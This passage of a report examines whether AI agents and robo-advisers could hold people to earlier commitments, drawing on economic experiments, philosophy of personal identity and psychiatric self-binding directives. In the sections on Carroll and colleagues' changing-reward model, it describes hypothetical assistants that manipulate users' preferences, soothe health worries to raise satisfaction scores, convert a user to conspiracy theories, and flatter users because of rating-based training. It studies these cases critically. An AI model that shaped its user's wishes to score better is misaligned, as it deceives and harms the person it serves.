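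Some companies limit how often clients can change their instructions. Capponi and colleagues report that the robo-adviser Wealthfront allowed one change of risk score a month. This limit would slow down a client who panicked twice in one month. But according to the same paper, Wealthfront also encouraged clients who tried to make more than three changes in a year to find another investment manager, and those were the clients who most needed restraint.

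### Who would enforce the commitment?

A third party can hold the key if, like Ulysses' crew, it has no reason to please the later self. A bank, an employer or a relative might do this, with the machine only carrying out instructions. Most of the commitment would then come from the third party.

A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, can hold funds without relying on one company to keep its promise. It is good at enforcing simple conditions, such as a release date. But it can adapt to the principal's needs only if somebody honestly supplies facts from outside the blockchain, such as whether the principal is ill. It also can't stop the principal from borrowing elsewhere.

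Commercial providers have a weaker reason to be firm, since their paying customer at any moment is the present self. The three-period saver would pay up to 2.9 per cent of its initial wealth for a perfect lock. In period 1, it would pay up to 5.5 per cent of the half it then holds to escape, which is almost as much money. A provider could be tempted to sell the lock to self 0 and then sell self 1 a release from it. A sophisticated self 0 would foresee this and refuse to pay for the lock, so a provider that wants to sell real commitment must first find a way to bind itself.

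Competition makes this harder, because a rival can offer to take over the account and charge the client less to get out of the commitment. Capponi and colleagues describe a related problem for robo-advisers. Clients tend to want less stock during a recession, when stocks offer the best reward for their risk, so an adviser can often do better by going against their wishes. But if the market then falls, clients who distrust algorithms will be less forgiving of a robo-adviser than of a human one.

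The provider may also earn money when the principal spends. According to Wagman, OpenAI took no cut of purchases through its wallet when the service launched. If a provider later depends on merchants' fees or advertising, it will have a conflict of interest that users cannot see. Wagman therefore proposes a duty of loyalty for consumer agents, like the duties of financial advisers. This would help protect users from merchants, but it would not settle whether the agent should be loyal to the self who set a spending limit or to the self who now wants to exceed it.

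### What the personal agents of 2026 allow

OpenAI launched dots in September 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing dots*, includes the heading "You're always in control", which is the opposite of what a commitment device offers.

The wallet that followed in November works on the same principle. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves the purchase with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that OpenAI extended the wallet to cheaper subscriptions in the United States in December, still requiring the user's approval for purchases. The present self therefore makes the final decision each time. This protects users from the agent's mistakes but gives an earlier self no power over a later one.

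Users may soon be able to set more general rules. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that an agreement between Visa and OpenAI would let users set spending caps, restrict which merchants an agent may pay, and decide when it needs approval. These rules restrict the agent. To restrict the user as well, a cap would have to apply to purchases the user makes without the agent, and the user would have to be unable to raise it immediately.

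OpenAI's system has limits that an individual user cannot lift, but someone else controls them. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that users with certain personal accounts can choose "Always allow", which lets an agent repeat an action without asking again. This saved approval does not override the restrictions of a managed workspace, such as an employer's, or OpenAI's own safety protections. A user who wanted a firm spending limit could in principle ask a trusted person to administer the account and, like Ulysses' crew, refuse later requests to lift the restriction.

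OpenAI expects people to delegate more to their agents over time, and Wagman predicts that users will approve a general instruction in advance instead of approving each purchase. That would bring personal agents closer to carrying out a stored plan, but a user who can withdraw the instruction at any moment can still abandon the plan.

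## Experiments on people who bind themselves, by contract and by algorithm

Economists have offered commitment devices to savers and smokers in field trials, and more recently have let programs trade for investors. The contracts helped on average, although in one trial most people who signed up broke their contract and lost money. The programs helped too, but most left the investor free to refuse.

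### Savings accounts and smoking contracts

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested an account that locked customers' money until they reached a date or a balance they had chosen. A Philippine bank offered it to 710 customers picked at random, and 202 (28 per cent) opened one. After a year, savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among those offered the account, including those who declined, than in a control group.

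Giné, Karlan and Zinman tested a harsher contract on Philippine smokers in 2010. Smokers who signed paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got their money back if they passed, and otherwise it went to charity. Only 11 per cent accepted, and the group offered the contract was 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group. If the offer made no difference to the people who refused it, roughly a quarter of those who signed stopped smoking because of the contract. The difference persisted in surprise tests at twelve months, after the contract had ended.

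Zhang and Greiner (2020), in *Time Inconsistency, Sophistication, and Commitment*, cite both trials among the evidence that commitment devices can work. In both, someone other than the customer held the money, and the smokers had to pass an objective test.

### Contracts that people chose and then broke

Savers can also choose a contract that harms them. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) offered low-income people in the Philippines an account with regular instalments. Each client chose their own savings plan and the penalty for defaulting on it. The study covered 913 households between 2011 and 2013, according to a summary, also titled *When Commitment Fails*, by IPA, the research organisation that carried out the trial.

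The offer greatly increased average bank savings, but 55 per cent of the clients defaulted and lost money. Both results are possible because a minority who save a great deal can raise the average while the majority pay penalties.

John suggests that many clients chose penalties too low to overcome their self-control problems. A saver who slightly underestimates their bias may pick a penalty just below the level that works and, like the three-period saver with a 5 per cent cancellation fee, end up worse off than with no contract.

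People's choices fit this explanation. Those whose survey answers suggested they were present-biased and aware of it were less likely to open the account. They also chose higher penalties and defaulted less. John concludes that the harm falls mainly on people who know they have a problem but misjudge its size.

Some clients may have defaulted for a good reason, such as losing a job, so at most 55 per cent of contracts failed because the penalty was too weak.

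### Does choosing a device show foresight?

In the standard model, only a sophisticated agent pays to restrict its later choices, so many economists have taken demand for commitment as a sign of sophistication. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin found some support for this view, because women whose survey answers suggested present bias were more likely to open the locked account. Other evidence is much less favourable.

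Zhang and Greiner tested the link in a laboratory in Sydney with 87 participants. They first asked how long each person would wait for a larger sum, starting from two different dates. Suppose someone would wait up to four extra weeks for $130 instead of taking $100 next week, but is more patient about the distant choice and would wait up to nine extra weeks if the $100 were due in five weeks. Zhang and Greiner then described a choice that the person would face in four weeks' time, between $100 a week later and $130 six weeks after that. The person should now prefer the $130, but expect to choose the $100 when the time comes.

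Each participant could leave the choice open or commit to it in advance, on various terms. The table shows how many of those with time-inconsistent answers chose to commit. The ranges cover two sizes of payment and both directions of bias, since about as many people became less patient about distant choices as became more patient.

| Terms | Share who accepted |
|---|---|
| Removes the later choice, at no cost | 16–31% |
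| Removes the later choice, costs $2 | 3–7% |
| Removes the later choice, adds three days to the wait | 8–19% |
| Removes the later choice, shortens the wait by three days | 44–55% |
| Leaves the later choice but penalises the tempting option | 0–7% |

A sophisticated participant should always accept a free lock, but fewer than a third did. In the fourth row, the lock came with a shorter wait, so even a naive participant should have taken it, because someone who expects to choose the $130 anyway gives up nothing. About half refused, and a lack of foresight cannot explain why.

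Neither time inconsistency nor a high working-memory score predicted who would accept a lock. Together they predicted interest in a savings commitment, but only in a hypothetical survey question. The study was small, it paid only six participants for their choices about time and commitment, and working memory is a doubtful measure of self-knowledge. Still, the refusals of the free lock and of the lock with a bonus suggest that many people simply dislike giving up a choice.

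More direct measures of foresight give similar results. Zhang and Greiner describe three studies, on work and on going to the gym, that asked people to predict their own behaviour. On average, participants foresaw a third or less of their present bias. In one of the studies, Carrera and colleagues gave people information that made them more aware of the bias, and demand for commitment contracts fell.

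Demand for a commitment device may not show whether a person foresees their own bias. A sophisticated person who expects surprises may refuse a device to keep some flexibility, and a naive one may accept it because it worked before. A provider therefore can't assume that its customers understand their own bias, or that the people who decline have none.

### A trading program that participants could not overrule

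Gaudeul and Giannetti (2021), in *Fostering the adoption of robo-advisors*, treat an automated adviser as a commitment device. They recruited students at the University of Pisa to trade three imaginary stocks, three times a day, for three weeks, and 409 completed the experiment. Participants traded alone for one of the first two weeks and with a program for the other. They then chose whether to use the program in the third.

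Traders in this market could expect to do worse if they showed the disposition effect, the common tendency to sell stocks that have gained and keep stocks that have lost. Each stock was in either a good state, with a 70 per cent chance of rising, or a bad state, with a 70 per cent chance of falling. It had an 80 per cent chance of staying in the same state from one round to the next. A stock that had just risen would therefore rise again 54.8 per cent of the time, so it was better to keep winners and sell losers.

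The program took over in every second round. One version was passive and made no trades. The active version calculated the probability that each stock was in its good state, and held the stock only if that probability was above one half. Some participants could override the program's decisions and others could not. Participants who chose a program without an override for the third week therefore committed themselves to its decisions in half of that week's rounds.

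Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023), in *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, a later version of the study, give these adoption rates:

| Program | No override | Override allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 27.4% | 37.0% |
| Active | 39.6% | 43.4% |

Most participants preferred to trade alone, although 55 per cent of them had shown the disposition effect and all of them could have expected to gain from the active program. The option to override made both programs more popular, but the preference for an override was clear only among those who had used the program in the second week, just before choosing. Half of this group adopted the active program when they could override it, compared with 19 per cent for the passive program without an override.

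### What overrides cost

Gaudeul and Giannetti measure the disposition effect as the share of gains that a trader sells minus the share of losses, which gives a number between −1 and 1. In the 2021 version, the program lowered this number by 0.142 over the first two weeks, and the option to override it raised the number by 0.065. Both effects are large relative to the average of 0.088 among participants who traded alone in the first week.

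The improvement came from the program's own trades. When Gaudeul and Giannetti looked only at what participants decided for themselves, the program made no significant difference, so participants had learned little from using it.

The damage from overrides is clearest in the first week. Compared with people trading alone, participants who could not override the active program had a disposition effect 0.409 lower. For those who could override it, the reduction was only 0.217. They overruled just 22 per cent of the program's decisions but lost nearly half of the benefit. Each decision had only two possible answers, such as keep or sell, so overruling a good decision meant making the bad one, and every override did twice the damage of a missed recommendation.

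Participants overruled the passive program only 12 per cent of the time, and having the option to do so had no measurable cost. Gaudeul and Giannetti observe that a skilled trader would have done the opposite, correcting the passive program often and leaving the active one alone.

### Who adopted the program, and why

The 2021 version concludes that the people who most needed the program were the least likely to adopt it. About 40 per cent of participants in the half with the weaker disposition effect adopted the program, compared with 32 per cent in the other half. The paper interprets this as a difference between sophisticated investors, who know their weakness, and naive ones, who don't.

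The 2023 version qualifies this conclusion. Participants' bias affected adoption only if they had traded alone in the second week, just before making their choice, and recent luck mattered more. Of the quarter whose own trades had turned out worst, 46 per cent adopted the program, compared with 31 per cent of the quarter whose trades had turned out best. Adoption also rose with the program's success, from 25 per cent where it had done worst to 41 per cent where it had done best. Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026) report in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* that Gaudeul and Giannetti likewise find, in the journal version published in 2025, that adoption depends mainly on how participants' results compare with the program's.

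One week was too short for a fair comparison. The program made only about 30 decisions in that time, so chance would typically move its success rate by around nine percentage points in either direction, while the active program's true advantage over a coin toss was less than five percentage points.

The program could bind people, but the reasons participants gave at the end suggest that few adopted it for that purpose. Of those who turned it down, 40 per cent wanted to keep control, 25 per cent thought it would hurt their results and 18 per cent enjoyed trading. Of those who adopted it, 48 per cent thought it improved their results, and others were glad to save time or stop thinking about the market. Only 5 per cent, or about seven people, said there were trades they should not make. Gaudeul and Giannetti conclude that awareness of self-control problems was probably not a main reason for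 adoption.

### Defaults that investors can override

Lambrecht and colleagues ran a longer experiment with 742 people in Britain. Each received £50 of experimental wealth to invest over ten weeks, and 100 of them, drawn at random, would be paid the final value of their portfolio. One group invested without help. A program sent the second group a recommended portfolio each week, based on a test of their attitude to risk. For the third group, the program carried out its recommendation unless the investor chose something else.

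Lambrecht and colleagues call the third treatment "hard", but the word means something different here from what it means in the Italian experiment.

| Treatment | If the investor does nothing | Can the investor overrule the program? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and Giannetti, "hard" | The program's decision takes effect | No |
| Gaudeul and Giannetti, "soft" | The program's decision takes effect | Yes |
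| Lambrecht and colleagues, "hard" | The recommended portfolio takes effect | Yes |
| Lambrecht and colleagues, "soft" | The old portfolio stays in place | Yes |

The British experiment therefore tests the effect of a default, and its investors kept all their options. Its "hard" program corresponds to the Italian "soft" one.

The default still had a large effect. Cash lost 10 per cent of its value every week, so an investor who held only cash throughout would have finished with about £17. In the last week, 38.7 per cent of those without help held only cash, compared with 25.2 per cent of those who received advice and 0.4 per cent of those with the default. Part of this gap arose because the first two groups began with all their money in cash, and it stayed there until they moved it.

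The gap also matters less than it seems to for some investors. The program recommended that the most cautious ones keep 93 per cent of their wealth in cash in the later weeks. Given their own attitude to risk, moving the other 7 per cent into cash would cost them only about 0.4 per cent of their wealth a week.

A better measure is how much investors lost by departing from the portfolio that suited their attitude to risk, expressed as a sure sum of money. The average loss was £10.00 without help, £5.37 with advice and £2.55 with the default. Advice saved investors an average of £4.63, and carrying it out automatically saved a further £2.82. Many investors who received advice never acted on it. Only 42 per cent of them visited the platform in the final week, and over the whole experiment they adjusted their portfolios in the right direction 40 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent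 for investors with the default.

Some investors overruled the default and did worse. A few were drawn to an asset that paid well in two cases out of three, although a mixture of the other assets always paid more. One of them wrote to the researchers, "I'll be overruling the bot from now on unless it changes its tune." Investors with the default also strayed further from the recommendation after a week in which all the risky assets fell.

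That last result resembles the behavior of the mean-variance investor, whose later selves reject the plan after heavy losses. But under the preferences built into the program, the best share of each asset doesn't depend on wealth, so an investor with those preferences has no reason to change course after a loss. Investors who did may have been disappointed in the program, or the lottery question may have measured their attitude to risk badly.

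The offer of a program did not attract more people to the experiment. About 80 per cent of those invited signed up by giving an email address, whether or not they had been told that a program would help them.

### An adviser that sends reminders

Bianchi and Brière (2024), in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, studied a robo-adviser in savings plans that French companies offer their employees. The adviser asks savers about their circumstances and attitude to risk, then proposes a portfolio. It later emails them if the portfolio drifts too far from the target. Savers can ignore both the proposal and the emails.

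By November 2018, the asset manager had made the service available to 646,884 employees, but only 14,635 (2.3 per cent) had subscribed. Bianchi and Brière compared these subscribers with people who began the questionnaire but did not subscribe. Subscribers paid more attention to their savings and stayed closer to their targets after an alert. Their returns rose by about 2.6 percentage points a year, partly because they held more shares. Subscribers chose the service themselves, so some of the difference may reflect other changes in their lives.

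Bianchi and Brière also calculated that subscribers would have earned only about 0.025 percentage points more a year if the program had rebalanced their portfolios without asking. Automatic execution was worth far more in the British experiment, where a risky asset could nearly triple or lose 90 per cent of its value in a week, and a neglected portfolio soon became unsuitable. The funds in the French plans moved much more slowly, and the emails reached savers when the drift was large.

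Savers were significantly less likely to follow the adviser's recommendations when markets fell, in late 2018 and again in February and March 2020. Those are the months when an investor who wants protection from their own panic needs the program to act. The small average cost of leaving people in control is therefore a poor guide to how much a commitment device would be worth during a crash.

### Mistakes, inertia and changes of preference

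All three studies of automated advisers measure how far investors fall short of a good portfolio, not whether their preferences changed over time. The French and British advisers mostly overcame inertia, which is a failure to act on a plan the investor may still support.

The disposition effect is a harder case. In *Fostering the adoption of robo-advisors*, Gaudeul and Giannetti connect it with present bias. If selling a winner gives immediate pleasure and selling a loser immediate pain, a trader might sincerely plan to sell losers but then fail to. That would be a true preference reversal, and a program the trader couldn't override would keep them from acting on it.

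But a trader may also keep losing stocks because they expect prices to bounce back. *Human vs. Machine*, a study of professional day-traders on the Copenhagen Stock Exchange, finds a substantial disposition effect among humans and almost none among algorithms. It attributes the difference partly to feelings about selling and partly to a belief that prices will return to earlier levels. Someone who holds that belief plans from the start to keep losing stocks, so a machine that enforced the plan would also enforce the bias. The Italian program helped such people only because the researchers, not the participants, had written its rule.

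An experiment on self-binding needs to record the participant's own plan before the temptation arises. A 2017 study by Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy, discussed by Gaudeul and Giannetti, came close to this. Automatic orders to sell at set prices reduced the disposition effect, but reminders of the prices at which participants had wanted to sell did not. Forgetting can't explain that difference. More likely, participants remembered their plan and still did not want to carry it out, which makes this the closest of these experiments to a machine that holds a person to an earlier decision.

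Newer work extends the question to AI. *Can Generative AI help Investors Avoid the Disposition Effect?*, a registered trial, recruits investors from a financial company's online community. But it concerns advice, and someone who already knows the plan and doesn't want to follow it may ignore a better adviser too.

Gaudeul and Giannetti propose letting participants vary how firmly they commit, for example by putting a price on overrides. If a participant set the price on Sunday and paid it on Wednesday, having learned nothing in between that the plan didn't already cover, that would be evidence of a real change of preference. The prices people chose, and how often they paid them, would also show whether users of such a program set their penalties too low, as the Philippine savers did.

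## Whose wishes should the machine follow when its principal changes?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine that Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant can follow either her earlier wishes or her current ones.

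Her request could have several causes. She may be tired and hungry, in which case she will regret the meal by morning. She may have learned something, for instance that her doctor misread a test and the diet was never necessary. Or she may have thought about it for months and decided she would rather enjoy her food than live a few years longer.

The assistant has the strongest reason to follow Alice's earlier instruction when she has a craving, because that is what she wrote it for. It has no reason to enforce the diet after the test result is corrected, since the earlier Alice would also have dropped it if she had known the correct result, and enforcing it would serve neither her nor the later Alice. The change of values is harder, because the later Alice is neither confused nor misinformed, and the earlier Alice would still object if she knew everything the later one knows.

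The assistant receives the same request in all three cases, and if Alice has a craving, she has a strong reason to present the request as a considered decision.

### Parfit's nobleman

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, gives an example of a lasting change of values. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse even if he asks for it, and years later he does ask.

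Parfit compares this with asking a friend never to give you cigarettes, even if you beg. The friend may ignore the begging because addiction clouds judgement. But most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release others from a promise made to him, and the older nobleman is of sound mind. If his wife is still bound, she must have made her promise to somebody else.

Parfit thinks she could reasonably believe this. On the view he explores, personal identity over time consists of connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits, that can be stronger or weaker. When they become weak enough, it makes sense to speak of a later self. (Parfit's selves can last for decades, unlike the economists' selves, which last for one period.) The young man told his wife that his ideals were essential to him. She may conclude that the man she made her promise to no longer exists,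 and that nobody else can release her from it.

This argument only partly supports the young man. If the older man is a different person for moral purposes, the estates he inherits belong to him, and the young man has given away someone else's property. Parfit compares successive selves with successive generations, and notes that most people do not think children are bound by their parents' commitments. So the wife may have a duty to keep her word, and her husband may still have a fair complaint against the arrangement.

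Part of the wife's reason is loyalty to the man she married, which a machine in her position would not have. The case for holding Alice's assistant to her earlier wishes is weaker still, because a new attitude to fast food is much too small a change to make her a different person. By Parfit's reasoning, she can release the assistant whenever she is thinking clearly.

### Pettigrew's weighted selves

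The philosopher Richard Pettigrew looks for a compromise between the selves. His article *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a summary of his book of the same name, treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self makes the current decisions, but it should give some weight to future selves, because its decisions affect them, and to past selves if their sacrifices put it where it is. It should add up the weighted values that the selves place on each option and choose the option with the highest total.

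In one of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando can sign an irrevocable pledge to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to sign now, but knows that in retirement he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Suppose the pledge is worth 6 to the present Fernando, and keeping the money is worth 10 to the retired one. He should sign if his present self gets more than 62.5 per cent (10/16) of the weight. Pettigrew thinks he should sign, partly because it is reasonable to give more weight to selves who resemble one's present self.

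Burri (2022) replies in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* with the case of Fernanda, who has the same preferences in the opposite order. She would like to spend the money on portraits, but knows that when she retires she will want to give it to charity. Pettigrew's argument implies that she should bind herself to buy the portraits. Burri finds it at least as reasonable to give her retired self more weight because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this, since its only strict requirement is that the weights add up to one, but the moral judgement then determines the weights and therefore the decision.

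The theory can also bring back time inconsistency. Suppose each self gives itself 70 per cent of the weight. Fernando signs, because 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 is more than 0.3 × 10 = 3. If the retired Fernando could reconsider, he would compare 0.7 × 10 = 7 with 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 and cancel the pledge. Carroll and colleagues raise this problem for any agent who reassesses the weights at every decision. A machine could store one set of weights and never revise them, just as it can store discount weights attached to calendar dates. Somebody would still have to choose those weights, and would probably favour the self of the day they chose them.

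### Psychiatric self-binding directives

Some people with bipolar disorder know they will refuse treatment when ill and will later wish someone had insisted. A self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, lets them consent in advance to compulsory treatment. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (2022), a person cannot revoke such a directive in the circumstances for which they wrote it. Such directives are therefore the closest legal practice to Alice's instruction.

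Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008. Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025), in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, describe its safeguards:

- An assessment must show that the person is capable of making the decision when they draw up the directive.
- The directive must state what should trigger it, what care the person wants, how long compulsory treatment may last, when the document expires and whom to contact.
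- A second, independent psychiatrist must review the case, and a judge must authorise the treatment.
- To amend or revoke the directive, the person must meet the same conditions as when they made it.

Under the last rule, a patient who has recovered can cancel the directive, but one in the middle of a severe manic episode cannot. The test is whether the patient has the capacity to decide, so nobody has to judge whether the new wish is wise. By this test Alice could cancel her ban at any time, because a craving for fast food does not make her incapable of deciding what to eat.

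German law, by contrast, lets people use an advance directive to refuse psychiatric treatment, and lets them revoke that directive without any formalities. Gloeckler and colleagues think this makes sense because a person who withdraws a refusal of treatment takes a relatively small risk. Designers of assistants could likewise make less risky changes easier, so that Alice could cancel a standing order for fast food immediately but would have to wait a day to lift a ban on it.

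Many patients like the idea of self-binding. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed the answers of 565 people with the condition to an online survey by a British charity. Of these, 82 per cent were in favour, and 89 per cent of supporters gave distorted thinking during illness as a reason. Among the 12 per cent who were against, about half had practical concerns and 40 per cent thought that their wishes when ill could be valid. Having been detained for treatment does not seem to explain the opposition, since 36 per cent of supporters had been detained at least once, compared with 25 per cent of opponents.

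However, only 5.6 per cent of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, and the question opened with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. Most respondents were probably well when they answered, in which case the survey mainly records the opinion of the self who does the binding.

van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed people with experience of the Dutch system: seven patients, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. Most of the patients and professionals saw greater autonomy for the patient as the main benefit, and many also valued the chance of early treatment. A psychologist recalled a patient whose stay in hospital could double in length if she waited for medication. Sometimes the directive did its work without compulsion, because a reminder of it persuaded the patient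 to accept care. But staff found it hard to decide when to activate a directive, and patients were disappointed when staff did not follow one. Few Dutch patients have a directive at all, and the legal procedure is long and complicated. The researchers found the patients through their clinicians, so they were unlikely to meet anyone who had fallen out with a psychiatrist over a directive.

The wish for early treatment causes a legal and moral difficulty. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (2025) explains that Dutch judges normally authorise compulsory care only as a last resort, when a mental disorder creates a risk of harm. A directive can allow treatment before the danger becomes that serious. But the earlier treatment starts, the more likely the patient is still competent to decide. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (2020) observes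 that these contracts usually apply when the patient is most likely legally competent. If the patient is competent, clouded judgement no longer justifies overruling them.

Some authors have proposed Ulysses contracts for people who receive organs from animals, to ensure they comply with infection controls. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* (2026) rejects the proposal because these patients do not expect a period of impaired judgement. Someone who wants a machine to enforce a diet or a savings plan usually does not expect one either. The psychiatric case therefore gives only limited support for a machine that overrules its principal, and none for one that ignores a competent change of mind.

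### When the machine can change the person

An assistant that talks to Alice every day can affect what she wants, whereas the nobleman's wife did not cause his ideals to fade. In Carroll and colleagues' second version of the story, the developer trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, but her earlier self, who asked for help, would be horrified.

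To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the standard model of a machine that acts step by step to earn reward. A reward function gives a score to everything the machine does. Normally this function is fixed, but here it depends on the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes their beliefs, emotions and preferences. The score for taking action a in situation s and arriving in situation s′ is

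R_θ(s, a, s′).

The machine's action affects both the next situation and the next cognitive state. A person in one state can also score what happens to them in another. For example, somebody sober can disapprove of what they will enjoy when drunk. The designer must therefore decide whose scores the machine should add up. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, of which four bear directly on commitment:

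- **Initial reward** uses the scores of the person as they were at the start, θ₀, for every step. It is the counterpart of the pre-committed strategy.
- **Real-time reward** scores each step by the person's state at that step, θₜ.
- **Final reward** scores all the steps by the person's state at the end.
- **The unanimity rule** allows a policy only if every reward function that the person could come to have scores it at least as high as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the machine must choose one that it cannot improve for one reward function without making it worse for another.

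### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a machine can show Bob a conspiracy theory or do nothing. At the next step, Bob is a believer if it showed him one and a sceptic if it did nothing. As a sceptic, he scores inaction at 10 and a conspiracy theory at −100. As a believer, he scores inaction at −100 and a conspiracy theory at 100. Suppose he starts as a sceptic and the machine acts ten times.

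| Objective | Total if the machine does nothing | Total if it always shows him theories |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | 100 | −1,000 |
| Real-time reward | 100 | 800 |
| Final reward | 100 | 1,000 |

Real-time reward favours converting Bob, because he dislikes only the first theory and enjoys the next nine. A machine that planned just two steps ahead would leave him alone, since it would get 0 for converting him and 20 for doing nothing. Final reward favours conversion even if the machine plans only one step ahead, because only the believer's opinion counts.

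Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems are trained on objectives similar to these. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time are close to optimising real-time reward. Chatbots are usually trained on ratings that people give after reading the answers, which is close to final reward and may help to explain why chatbots flatter their users. Neither objective would make an assistant reliably protect a plan that its user made earlier.

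Real-time reward can even favour an action that the person never wants. In another example, someone initially scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once the machine has influenced them, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20, so they prefer inaction in both states. Yet over ten steps inaction totals 50, while influencing them for nine steps and then doing nothing totals 185, because the influenced person gives higher scores to everything. The objective adds scores from different selves as if they were on one scale.

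### What goes wrong with the initial preferences

Initial reward protects Bob if he starts as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, the machine will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he becomes a sceptic by chance, it will turn him back into a believer despite his objections. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob for his preferences again from time to time may not help, because the machine will have kept him a believer who wants more conspiracy theories.

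Lock-in can also prevent people from discovering what they like. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which players come to enjoy whatever task they perform. A player who begins by caring only about serving dishes might pick up an onion in passing and start to like preparing food. A robot that serves the player's initial preferences has a reason to block the way to the onions, even when using them would improve the score. A perfect lock on the three-period saver restricts only what self 1 can do, but blocking the onions would also influence what the later self wants.

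Optimizing initial reward can also have the opposite effect and turn the person into someone who hates the plan. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's example of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing this ambition, but his assistant could motivate him to, and once he becomes a poet he will dislike the life. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will make him a poet and keep him writing, even though he then gives every further step a score of −10.

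The assistant's behavior is defensible up to a point, since Derek cared more about poetry than about happiness. But he formed that ambition before he had lived as a poet, and under initial reward nothing he learns from the experience can count. Final reward is no better, because Derek regains his old ambition when he stops writing and then approves of all the poetry he wrote. The assistant therefore keeps him writing until the last step and then lets him stop.

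| Objective | Bob, starting as a sceptic | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Leave him alone | Make him a poet and keep him one |
| Real-time reward | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | Convert him | Keep him writing until the last step |
| Unanimity rule | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

### Why the scores cannot settle the matter

Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is lying on the couch scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She does not want nudges when she is tired, but once she has exercised and has more energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's.

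Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, but a rule that uses only the scores must treat the two cases alike. Distinguishing them requires knowing how the person's preferences changed and whether the person has reason to trust their judgement in the new state, which the model leaves out. The model also combines beliefs, moods and values in θ, so Alice's craving, her corrected test result and her new view of life would all appear as changes in her reward function. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that current methods of learning people's preferences cannot reliably separate these kinds of change.

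### The unanimity rule

The unanimity rule avoids choosing between the selves by giving each a veto. Bob's sceptical self considers any policy that shows him even one conspiracy theory worse than inaction, so the machine must do nothing. Derek's unhappy poet self vetoes any attempt to turn him into a poet, and Diana's tired self vetoes the nudges.

The rule sometimes permits action. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor undecided, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the machine may encourage either career, though its choice between them is arbitrary. Similarly, there were savings plans that every self of the three-period saver preferred to the equilibrium. Those selves disagreed only about how to divide consumption over time, whereas Bob's disagree about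 whether conspiracy theories are worth having.

The rule also gives a veto to selves who would exist only if the machine created them. Suppose an assistant could warn Bob about false stories. As a sceptic, Bob would welcome the warnings, but the assistant could turn him into a believer who might hate them. The rule would then forbid a useful service because a self who need never exist might object.

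It is also unclear what inaction means for a machine that is already enforcing a plan. If Alice can easily order the food herself, an assistant that refuses to help leaves her roughly where she would be without it. If the assistant controls her bank account, its refusal takes away an option she would otherwise have, and the later Alice could veto the arrangement. Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction can be hard to define in practice.

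*Constructive Alignment* (2026) responds that the unanimity rule makes alignment trivial unless one adds a standard for judging changes in preferences. It proposes to build on the changing-reward model by addressing how to judge those changes. This seems to be the right direction, since such a standard could justify dismissing the believer's veto on the grounds that manipulation produced him. But the people who write the standard will decide which changes count as improvements, and they may disagree about Fernanda's portraits as much as Burri and Pettigrew do.

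A less demanding test comes from the debate about "nudges", the small changes that governments and companies make to influence people's choices. Carroll and colleagues report that L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge can make people approve of it, and suggests requiring their approval both before and after. Bob's conversion fails Pettigrew's test because the sceptic objects, and the nobleman's arrangement fails because the older man objects.

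### Consent, narrow scope and an end date

Defenders of self-binding can reply that these examples involve machines with unlimited power over a person and no end date, while a sensible commitment device would have limited power and an end date. Alice could write an instruction modelled on a Dutch directive. It might cover only fast-food orders in the evening, expire after three months, and let her cancel on a day's notice. The assistant could refuse an order but not try to change her opinions about food.

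These limits address much of what went wrong. Bob never agreed to the conspiracy theories, so requiring consent rules out his conversion. Banning persuasion removes a machine's most direct way to lock in a preference. Derek could ask his assistant to push him to write for a year, then let the arrangement expire if he hated it. Expiry works less well if the machine has already shaped the person's wishes, because Bob would renew if he had become a believer.

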